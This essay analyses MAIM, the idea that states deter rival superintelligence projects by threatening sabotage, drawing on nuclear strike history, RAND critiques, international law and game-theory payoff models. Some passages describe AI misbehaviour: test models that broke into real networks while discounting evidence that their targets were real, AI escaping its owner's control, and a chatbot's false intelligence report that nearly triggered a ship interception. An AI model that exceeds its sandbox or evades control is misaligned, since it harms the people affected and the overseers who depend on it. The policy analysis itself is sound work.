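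Kennedy feared that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) argues that such fears tend to be overblown. Eight years after China's first nuclear test, Richard Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations. With hindsight, Washington was probably right not to attack China's nuclear programme, although nobody could have known that in 1963.

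Supporters of MAIM could fairly answer that China's first bomb did not weaken the American arsenal, whereas a rival's superintelligence might. Whether the Chinese case is reassuring therefore depends on how large an advantage superintelligence would give. But the case still shows that a government can badly misjudge what a rival will do with a new weapon, and that waiting can turn out better than its leaders expect.

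### When states attack, and how well it works

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies conflicted. Fear of retaliation or of international condemnation did little to explain why states held back.

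Fuhrmann's histories of individual cases seem to contradict that last finding. The United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it feared the consequences, and India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. Both can be true, since such fears may have decided a few cases without creating a general pattern. The published study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about how much a nuclear arsenal would discourage an attack.

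When states attacked the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons, that country always had an undemocratic government. But there is no close historical precedent for the usual MAIM scenario, in which China is behind in AI and threatens projects in the United States, a democracy.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that an attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. This prediction held for 13 years and then failed. They also predicted that an attack would not work well, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild without foreign help. So far this second prediction has held up better.

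Their explanation fits earlier cases too. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but it missed some and didn't know that others existed. In 1943 Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on a German-controlled heavy water plant in Norway and set production back by only a few months.

The effect of an attack also depends on how advanced the target's programme is. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, argues that a state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find a supplier. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials have a greater stake in doing so. An attack may even convince a hesitant government that it needs a bomb. The best time to attack is therefore early, when the evidence of danger is weakest, as in the model of strikes on compute.

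Attacks also seem to work best when the target depends on foreign suppliers. France refused to rebuild Osirak, which made the damage permanent, though Iraq found other suppliers for its enrichment work. Iran needed much less outside help. This makes sabotage a less promising replacement for chip controls. A China that made its own chips would be more like Iran than Syria, so an attack would delay it least when export controls no longer worked.

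### Whether a threat alone ever stopped a programme

Deterrence is supposed to make an attack unnecessary, so the more relevant cases are those in which a state stopped its nuclear programme because it feared an attack. A few cases may qualify, but none is clear.

North Korea is probably the strongest example of a threat to attack a nuclear programme working. Inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants in 1992, and in 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing them. William Perry, then defense secretary, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it." North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for a promise of fuel oil and new reactors, so the threat alone doesn't explain the agreement. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

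US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran halted its work on a warhead in 2003. The United States invaded Iraq that year, so fear of attack is a plausible reason. But Iran kept developing enrichment, the part of the programme that other states later bombed. Libya gave up its weapons programme the same year, after talks that offered an end to its isolation. The Belfer Center brief notes that Iran and Iraq also approached Washington at various times, offering to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations.

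In the 1980s India and Pakistan came closer to the mutual threat that MAIM describes, since each considered attacking the other's nuclear facilities. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, but both continued their programmes and tested bombs in 1998. They responded to their shared vulnerability by protecting their programmes, whereas MAIM depends on states responding by restraining their AI programmes.

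These cases may make threats look less effective than they are, because a government that never starts a weapons programme for fear of attack leaves little evidence, while one that ignores the threat is well documented. If the strikes on Iran have discouraged some other country, as Lawfare suggested they might, outsiders may not find out for decades.

Iran's recent behaviour is still a problem for MAIM, whose supporters expect the threat of sabotage to help them win inspections. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also worried that information from inspections might leak. Western governments called this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026),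 and Iran may well be using the threats as an excuse. The threats have not stopped construction either. Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026) during the busiest year of work there. In July, US intelligence analysts concluded that military strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026).

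Unlike a state that has only been threatened, Iran has little reason to believe that letting inspectors back in would protect it, because it was still admitting them when the bombing started. A threat of sabotage works only if the target expects to be left alone when it complies. Libya's example also weakens that expectation, because NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader eight years after he gave up his weapons programme.

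### How AI projects differ

Most states whose nuclear programmes were attacked were much weaker than their attackers, and almost none had nuclear weapons. The main exception was Israel. Iraq fired Scud missiles at its Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed by a wide margin. In 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites but didn't. No state has destroyed an important part of a nuclear power's weapons programme, which is roughly what MAIM would require of China or the United States.

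Nuclear material is also easier to recognise than dangerous AI. Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while a bomb needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model, however, may both write software for customers and help design its successor. Governments disagreed widely about Osirak even though nuclear material can be measured, so they would probably disagree more about an AI project.

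Assets that survive an attack may be a bigger problem with AI than with nuclear programmes. Iran's enriched uranium, its most valuable nuclear asset, fits into portable cylinders, but it is a single stockpile that someone could seize or bury. An AI developer can keep copies of a trained model in several countries.

An enrichment plant is small enough to hide inside a mountain, but the largest data centers are hard to put underground, which gives the attacker one advantage against AI projects. An AI developer would therefore find it harder to copy Iran's response to being bombed, at least while training requires such large sites.

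Commercial use complicates both attacking a programme and giving it up. States have bombed civilian nuclear facilities before. Bushehr was meant to generate electricity when Iraq attacked it in the 1980s, and Osirak was officially a research reactor. But while a country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power without much harm to its economy, a government that gave in to a threat against its AI projects might have to stop private companies from doing some of their most profitable work. Abecassis thinks a frightened government might instead let those companies press ahead, because interfering could spoil any chance it had of winning.

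## Whether a state would carry out the threat, and how it could escalate

The states closest to superintelligence have nuclear weapons. A government that attacked their data centers would risk a response far more damaging than the attack, and both sides would know this in advance. Its threat deters rivals only if they believe it is willing to take that risk.

### Objections from RAND

In March 2025, the month the MAIM paper appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr wrote in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that they doubted the threat was credible and feared it would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated their case and proposed an alternative.

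One objection is that each country has hundreds of sites that matter to AI, too many for the other to hit without nuclear weapons. This somewhat overstates how many sites an attacker would need to hit. In the strike model described earlier, hitting several dozen targets was enough to delay a country by several years, and a government that only wanted to disrupt one project for a few months could attack fewer. But even a dozen missiles landing in Texas or Inner Mongolia would probably start a war, so needing fewer targets doesn't make the threat much more believable.

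The RAND paper also argues that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which leaders should act. This is a bigger obstacle to missile strikes than to covert sabotage. A spy agency might quietly corrupt a training run on a strong suspicion, but a president who ordered missile strikes would have to justify them to the public and to allies.

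Mazarr adds that the threat may only work for a limited time, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. This assumes that superintelligence arrives quickly and gives its owner strong defences at once, but elsewhere in the essay Mazarr argues that the change will be gradual. MAIM's supporters, however, worry about a sudden leap. If they are right, a state that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival reaches superintelligence, without being able to tell when that will happen.

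Another RAND objection, described earlier, is that a victim of sabotage loses no more than a state that stops voluntarily. But a state that gave up only fully automated research would keep its data centers, and could still sell AI services and use AI in its armed forces. If missiles destroyed the data centers, it would lose all of that too. The objection is stronger against a demand to stop AI development altogether, or against a covert attack that ruins a single training run.

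### Retaliation by the victim

In their critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable and find most of them missing or uncertain in MAIM.

| Why nuclear retaliation deters | Their doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | AI progress comes in small steps |
| The target can see missiles coming | A rival may hide its progress, or outsiders may misjudge how dangerous it is |
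| The target knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks could disable |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Owners can rebuild data centers or train elsewhere |
| Warheads stay inert until someone launches them | An AI system might escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments do not yet act on MAIM's logic |

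Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of these doubts by arguing that MAIM works by disrupting projects and so needs neither retaliation nor attribution, but this doesn't address retaliation by the victim. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can deter an attack on its data centers as it would any other attack. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project would therefore carry some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike would carry more. China's leaders might prefer to accept the risks of an American superintelligence.

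A rough calculation shows that a small change in the risk of nuclear war could decide whether an attack is justified. In the earlier example of false alarms, about 30% of alarms were correct and half of the attacks worked, so an attack had about a 15% chance of stopping a dangerous project. Suppose a government thought a rival's superintelligence would be exactly as bad as a nuclear war. It should attack only if doing so raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 15 percentage points. But most attacks only delay a project. If the delay prevented disaster in one case out of five, the limit would fall to 3 points.

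Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war precisely enough to tell 3% from 15%, so sensible advisers could disagree about whether to carry out the same attack. The target couldn't reliably predict the state's decision. That uncertainty might make the target cautious, or encourage it to continue its project as if the threat were a bluff.

Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack on the countries that have them. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed strategic bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas MAIM might require a government to start a conflict in peacetime. Delaney similarly thinks a Chinese attack on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

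China could also exploit American doubts without attacking anything. Delaney suggests it could claim to have hidden malicious code in American AI models, whether or not it had. If Washington couldn't rule this out, it might hesitate to use the models for sensitive military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work.

### Whether the race itself is the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They write that if rational states take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". An agreed escalation ladder would at least give the states a sequence of steps to follow.

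This is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a calm race in which nobody considers sabotage. If Beijing would consider attacking anyway, Washington is safer knowing roughly what would provoke an attack, and both are safer if they have milder responses than missiles.

An escalation ladder is a weaker answer to doubts about resolve, because it doesn't make the most severe steps any more believable. A rival that expects the threatening state to stop at cyberattacks need only prepare for those. A public threat also adds a danger, because a government that has announced a red line loses credibility whenever a rival crosses it unpunished. It may then attack to protect its reputation even when it doubts that the project is dangerous.

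The claim that escalation is unavoidable also seems too strong. In the 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it, even though no cooperation between the two governments held it back.

### Pressure to strike first

The RAND paper predicts that each side will watch the other's AI projects with "an intensity verging on paranoia". If one side thought the other was about to attack, or that its own chance to attack was disappearing, it would have a reason to attack first. Game theorists have modelled this pressure, but it also depends on what leaders believe about AI, rightly or wrongly.

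Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how strong the pressure would be. In one of the volume's papers, James Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work, because the attacker could never test such a complicated strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. He adds that a nuclear state can answer any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, so even a rival with much better AI would gain limited leverage over it.

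A government that accepted Fearon's argument would have much less reason to attack. But Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns in the same volume that a state may feel compelled to strike if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The argument would prevent such a strike only if frightened leaders found it convincing.

The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes discussed earlier, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks racing pushes companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Under MAIM, a faster race would leave less time for false alarms to occur, but also less time to check each one.

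### Mistaken evidence and mistaken attackers

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

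*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made them look reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

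*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, says that this could have led to human extinction, but that goes well beyond the evidence. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war", and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. Boarding the ship might have caused a serious crisis, but Beijing could have responded in many ways short of war. Officials also caught the mistake, though very late.

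The same kind of mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless data center. In the earlier example, waiting for a second, independent alarm raised the share of correct alarms from 30% to 77%. A chatbot that merges public records with intercepts can make a single error look like agreement between two sources, so officials might think they had a second alarm when they didn't. According to CNN, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

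In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, cites strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. The ship case doesn't contradict him, because boarding it would have been a deliberate act. But leaders can deliberately start a war because of an error.

A government may also misjudge who attacked it. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' networks during internal tests in 2026. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real.

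No government ordered these break-ins. But if one of the models had entered a Chinese AI company's network, investigators in Beijing might have traced it to an American developer and mistakenly concluded that the US government had ordered the intrusion. Finding the computer or company behind an intrusion doesn't show who ordered it, or whether anyone did. The developer could offer its internal records as proof, but a suspicious foreign government might not believe them. A saboteur could also claim that an attack was a test gone wrong.

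Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution even harder, because it could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. Russia, for example, could try to sabotage an American project and make the attack look Chinese.

Even if the threat of sabotage works when the attacker can't be identified, the victim of an attack still has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and it could retaliate against an innocent suspect. Anonymity also makes it harder for the victim to deter attacks by threatening retaliation. Such threats work better against missiles, whose origin would be obvious, than against a hidden cyberattack.

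### Attacks that hit more than the project

Building data centers away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, wouldn't keep an attack on AI research from disrupting other services that run on the same machines. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, for example, disrupted banks across the Gulf.

Armed forces are also becoming more dependent on AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to make the US military "AI-first". Schuler describes plans to use AI for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and hitting targets. If a strike on a training run also cut off software that commanders relied on, they might think a much larger attack had begun. Delaney warns that the victim could see even a limited attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

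Some attacks, such as assassinations, would do little damage to infrastructure but could still cause outrage. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions in order, from cyberattacks and covert damage to data centers, through assassinations of leading researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Killing researchers would not disrupt the public's banks or phones, but a government might find it harder to forgive than a burnt-out building, and it could not replace the dead as it could damaged chips.

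### The unequal positions of the United States, China and Russia

States differ in what they would gain and lose from sabotage, so their threats are not as equal as the word "mutual" suggests. The United States leads in AI, so it has the least reason to sabotage anyone, although its long-range forces are the best able to do it. If China made enough good chips to catch up, the United States would have more reason to threaten Chinese projects.

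China has more reason to want American projects delayed, but it may have better options than attacking them. Mueller suggests that China could follow closely behind, let the United States reach advanced AI first, and then use it more effectively. Espionage would suit this strategy better than sabotage, which would destroy work that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system that a private company had built.

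Chip controls make it harder for China to follow closely behind the United States. Delaney notes that China might not be able to compete even with a stolen copy of the best American model, because it has less compute. The controls may therefore push China away from copying and towards sabotage. If China had plenty of its own chips, it would have less need to attack, at the same time as the United States was losing its chip leverage.

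Beijing also has a credibility problem. Delaney points out that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for another bluff. If China did attack, it would probably have to restrain its own projects too. Washington might accept a mutual slowdown, but it would be much less likely to give way while China kept developing AI at full speed.

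Russia has a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Threatening Russia's few AI projects would do little to restrain it, so other states would have to threaten ordinary military retaliation. They could also try to convince Moscow of Fearon's view that its nuclear weapons would still protect it from a rival with superintelligence.

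### Sabotage and the law on the use of force

Researchers at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and sabotage can be a proportionate response.

Existing law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. It makes exceptions for action that the Security Council authorises and for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if the model could later help carry one out.

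Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Attacking a data center because it might produce a dangerous system in several months would not meet this test. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

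Some kinds of sabotage may not count as a use of force under international law. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding guide by legal experts, treats a cyberattack as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. Malware that wrecked a data center's cooling equipment could qualify, but malware that quietly spoiled a training run probably wouldn't. It might still break other rules, such as the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. International law doesn't generally ban spying, the lowest step on MAIM's ladder.

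The Charter's ban on threats is a particular problem for MAIM, because a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. A government's public promise to bomb any data center that crossed a red line would probably itself be illegal. A treaty such as the one Yudkowsky proposed would not make it legal to threaten countries that refused to sign, because the Charter takes precedence over other treaties.

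These rules may not stop a frightened government, but they can still affect escalation. A state whose data centers come under armed attack has the right to defend itself by force, and its allies may lawfully help it.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the opposite of MAIM. Under this strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would also gather better intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt. He considers this resilience the most important element.

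He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Turning a discovery into a factory or a weapon would often take years, so no single moment would justify a war. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate disasters, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, which bombing another country's data centers would do little to prevent. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts also expect gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

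Anthropic's figures on automated research only partly support this view. They show no sharp threshold, but they do show that gradual change can be fast. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change leaders' calculations, and that leaders might act rashly if they believed, even wrongly, that one was near.

Mazarr also admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Resilience would give each side another reason to keep its word, because an attack would probably fail and the victim could still retaliate. He takes this idea from the Cold War, but a missile on a submarine is easier to protect than an AI project. The missile only has to survive until someone launches it, while a data center has to keep running for months with power, cooling and a supply of new chips.

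This strategy would work less well if a rival lost control of its own AI, because Washington would have promised not to interfere and well-protected American data centers wouldn't stop the escaped system. For that case, Mazarr's plan relies on general preparations, such as stronger cybersecurity, disaster planning and research on controlling AI. These might limit the harm from a modest system, but they would do little to reassure someone who expects a superintelligence to overcome every defense.

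In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to rely on resilience. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons changed. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep as many options as possible open for American leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

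An advantage of this approach over MAIM is that Washington doesn't need to know exactly when a Chinese project becomes dangerous, which spies may be unable to find out. But if a rival's weapons improved faster than American defences, Washington would face the same choice about whether to attack, with less time to decide.

Mueller's paper in the volume by Kreps and colleagues explains why defence alone may not be enough. The defender has to do most of the spending in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Defence also deters attacks only if a failed attempt leaves the attacker worse off. If a cyberattack costs almost nothing and nobody can trace it, a state may keep trying even when each attempt is very likely to fail. Some defensive strategies include destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them, which would bring back the risk of war that resilience was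 supposed to reduce.

Mueller therefore also considers rewards for restraint, such as greater transparency or agreements to share technology. Delaney mentions a more unusual reassurance, in which the United States would give its AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and have them block attempts to build a successor without this rule. He thinks this might help a little, but doubts that the United States would restrict itself this way or that any promise would bind a country once it had overwhelming power.

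### Whether data centers should stay vulnerable

Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, while MAIM needs the largest projects to remain exposed to sabotage. One reason to leave them exposed is that better cyber defence could make physical attack a rival's only option. Delaney therefore lists avoiding SL5, the highest level of security against hackers, among the policies a supporter of MAIM might choose. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what a project was doing and disrupt it without missiles.

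A reader who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated even if AI developers no longer needed huge data centers, so that each could still disrupt the other. The reader also counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. On this view, weak security could make physical attacks less necessary by letting the state that is behind catch up.

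However, a project that is vulnerable to attacks MAIM's supporters would approve of is also vulnerable to other attacks. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken its economy, even if neither feared superintelligence. A data center that its owner had left exposed for the sake of stability would be an easier target in that war.

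Hardening data centers creates a different problem because it looks the same whatever its purpose. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would protect its data centers, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation, leaving open the possibility of a decisive American victory. Mazarr proposes protecting the data centers while promising restraint. Chinese satellite images would show similar construction in both cases, so China would have to guess which strategy the United States was following.

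People who disagree about whether to protect training runs from sabotage could still support some of the same measures. Governments could keep banking, hospital and military software off the sites that train the most advanced models, and make sure those services could move elsewhere in an emergency. An attack on a training site would then do less harm to the public and look less like the start of a general war, while the training run would remain vulnerable. A government that fears an attack on its own project more than it fears a rival's superintelligence would want to protect the run too, but the rival could then do the same.

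## Game-theory models and exercises

As far as anyone knows, no government has yet had to decide whether to defy a threat to sabotage its AI projects. Researchers have tried to work out what a government would do. Some use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Others run exercises in which people play the governments.

### How likely sabotage must be to deter

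Suppose a state is deciding whether to start a project. It gains G if the project succeeds, loses K if a rival stops it, and gets nothing if it holds back. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, the project is worth on average

(1 − s) × G − s × K

The state holds back only if this is less than zero, which means that

s > G / (G + K)

If a successful AI project is worth 100 to a state and a failed one costs only the 10 the state spent on it, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter the state from trying. If failure costs 100, anything over 50% is enough.

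The rival has to notice the project, decide to attack and do enough damage. If it had an 80% chance at each step, s would be about 51%. So even a capable and determined rival might fall far short of 91%.

A rival that can't raise s, the chance that sabotage works, can instead raise K, the cost of failure, by threatening things the other state values besides the project. If K were 400, sabotage would only have to work 20% of the time to deter. Weak denial therefore pushes states towards punishment. As Abecassis wrote for MIRI, denial may not be enough to deter unless it makes failure nearly certain.

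Sabotage usually delays a project instead of ending it, which makes deterrence harder. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a state, and half that if sabotaged. If the state loses only another 10 from the sabotage, it gains 40 even when sabotage is certain, so the threat of such sabotage cannot deter it.

| How often sabotage must work to deter, if success is worth 100 | Sabotage costs 10 | Sabotage costs 100 | Sabotage costs 400 |
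|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage ends the project | 91% | 50% | 20% |
| Sabotage delays it, and half of the gain remains | Cannot deter | 67% | 22% |
| Sabotage delays it, and 80% of the gain remains | Cannot deter | 83% | 24% |
| Sabotage ends it, but a rival wins (a loss of 100) unless the project succeeds | 95% | 67% | 33% |

The closer the race, the more of its gain a state loses to a delay. Losing six months would matter little to a state that was three years ahead, but could wipe out the advantage of a state that was three months ahead. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter a state with a small lead more easily than one with a large lead.

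When the penalty is large, it hardly matters whether sabotage ends the project or only delays it. But the rival then has to convince the state that it would start a much bigger fight. The last row also shows that a state is harder to deter if it thinks someone else will win in its place, so a threat works better when each side believes the other is also holding back.

### Root's model of mutual sabotage

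*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which RAND published in June, presents a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Root finds that cooperation produces the most economic growth but that both countries choose sabotage.

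The invented payoffs below have the same structure, with the American payoff first.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging it and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and get 2, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual sabotage is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

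This supports only half of the case for MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that rivals would be willing to sabotage each other, but hope that the threat will make attacks unnecessary. In this game, both countries carry out the attacks.

Root then adds three complications to the game: possible "wonder weapons" after an AGI breakthrough, then repeated play, then the option of a preemptive strike. Each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating in later rounds. AGI may be different because the winner might have no reason to fear its rival's later moves.

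Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as AI misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that does not do what its developers intended. These dangers could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation.

To illustrate with the invented payoffs, suppose any sabotage makes a disaster more likely, lowering each country's payoff by 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating. But if the rival is already sabotaging, doing the same yields 0, while cooperating yields −1. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

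These results depend on how the modeller ranks the payoffs. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, disputes that the AI race fits that model at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player must do better by betraying a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it. Someone who thinks that a lone winner would probably lose control of its AI should rank mutual cooperation higher.

### When racing pays

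*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, models racing rather than sabotage. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries lose c, because a reckless project endangers everyone.

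Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If that exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. If c is larger, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries go carefully and one where both race.

For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that races, then the head start is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16.

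| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go carefully | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | Racer 66, other 34 | Racer 56, other 24 |
| Both race | 50 each | 40 each |

Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the RAND model, this is true only if the shared danger outweighs the benefit of a head start and each country expects the other to hold back.

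The model may overstate a country's incentive to race once its rival has started. It counts the harm c only once, so a second reckless project adds no danger. If the second project added harm of more than 16, the other country would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced.

The model also assumes that the countries are equal and agree about the benefits and risks. But the United States has far more compute than China, and their leaders may not agree about the danger.

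### Why catching cheats quickly matters

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. In one version, both stay careful as long as neither races, but if either does, both race from then on. Leaving aside any profits before AGI arrives, restraint is stable if

(chance that AGI arrives this round) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

In the example that sets the harm from the danger at 10, restraint fails when the countries choose only once. When they choose repeatedly, it holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 62.5%, because a country that cheats gets only a one-round head start before its rival starts racing too.

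A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month. Neither side gains by cheating if the other can catch it within a month. But if cheating would go unnoticed for two years, AGI has about a 71% chance of arriving in that time, and restraint breaks down. This supports Delaney's view that a lasting MAIM standoff would depend on verification, without which each side would feel pressure to break out first.

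Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if careful development earns more than racing in the meantime. An agreement might therefore be easier to reach while AGI still seems distant, though leaders might then see less need for one.

The study leaves out sabotage, but its formula suggests how a threat might help. Suppose expected sabotage cut a racing country's chance of being first from 70% to 60%. The head start would then be worth only 8, less than the danger of 10, so the country would no longer gain by racing against a careful rival.

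This is much smaller than the 91% chance of success that deterrence needed in the first model. Less is needed here because a state that holds back gives up only its reckless methods and keeps an even chance of being first, whereas in the first model it gave up the whole prize. A threat against dangerous methods should therefore work more easily than a threat against any attempt to build superintelligence, if spies can tell reckless projects from careful ones. The calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

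### Does MAIM have a stable equilibrium?

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, suggests that a MAIM standoff could bring stability much as mutual assured destruction did. Some critics reply that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. They argue that superintelligence could be worth so much, perhaps infinitely much, that a state would always rather pursue it and risk sabotage than hold back.

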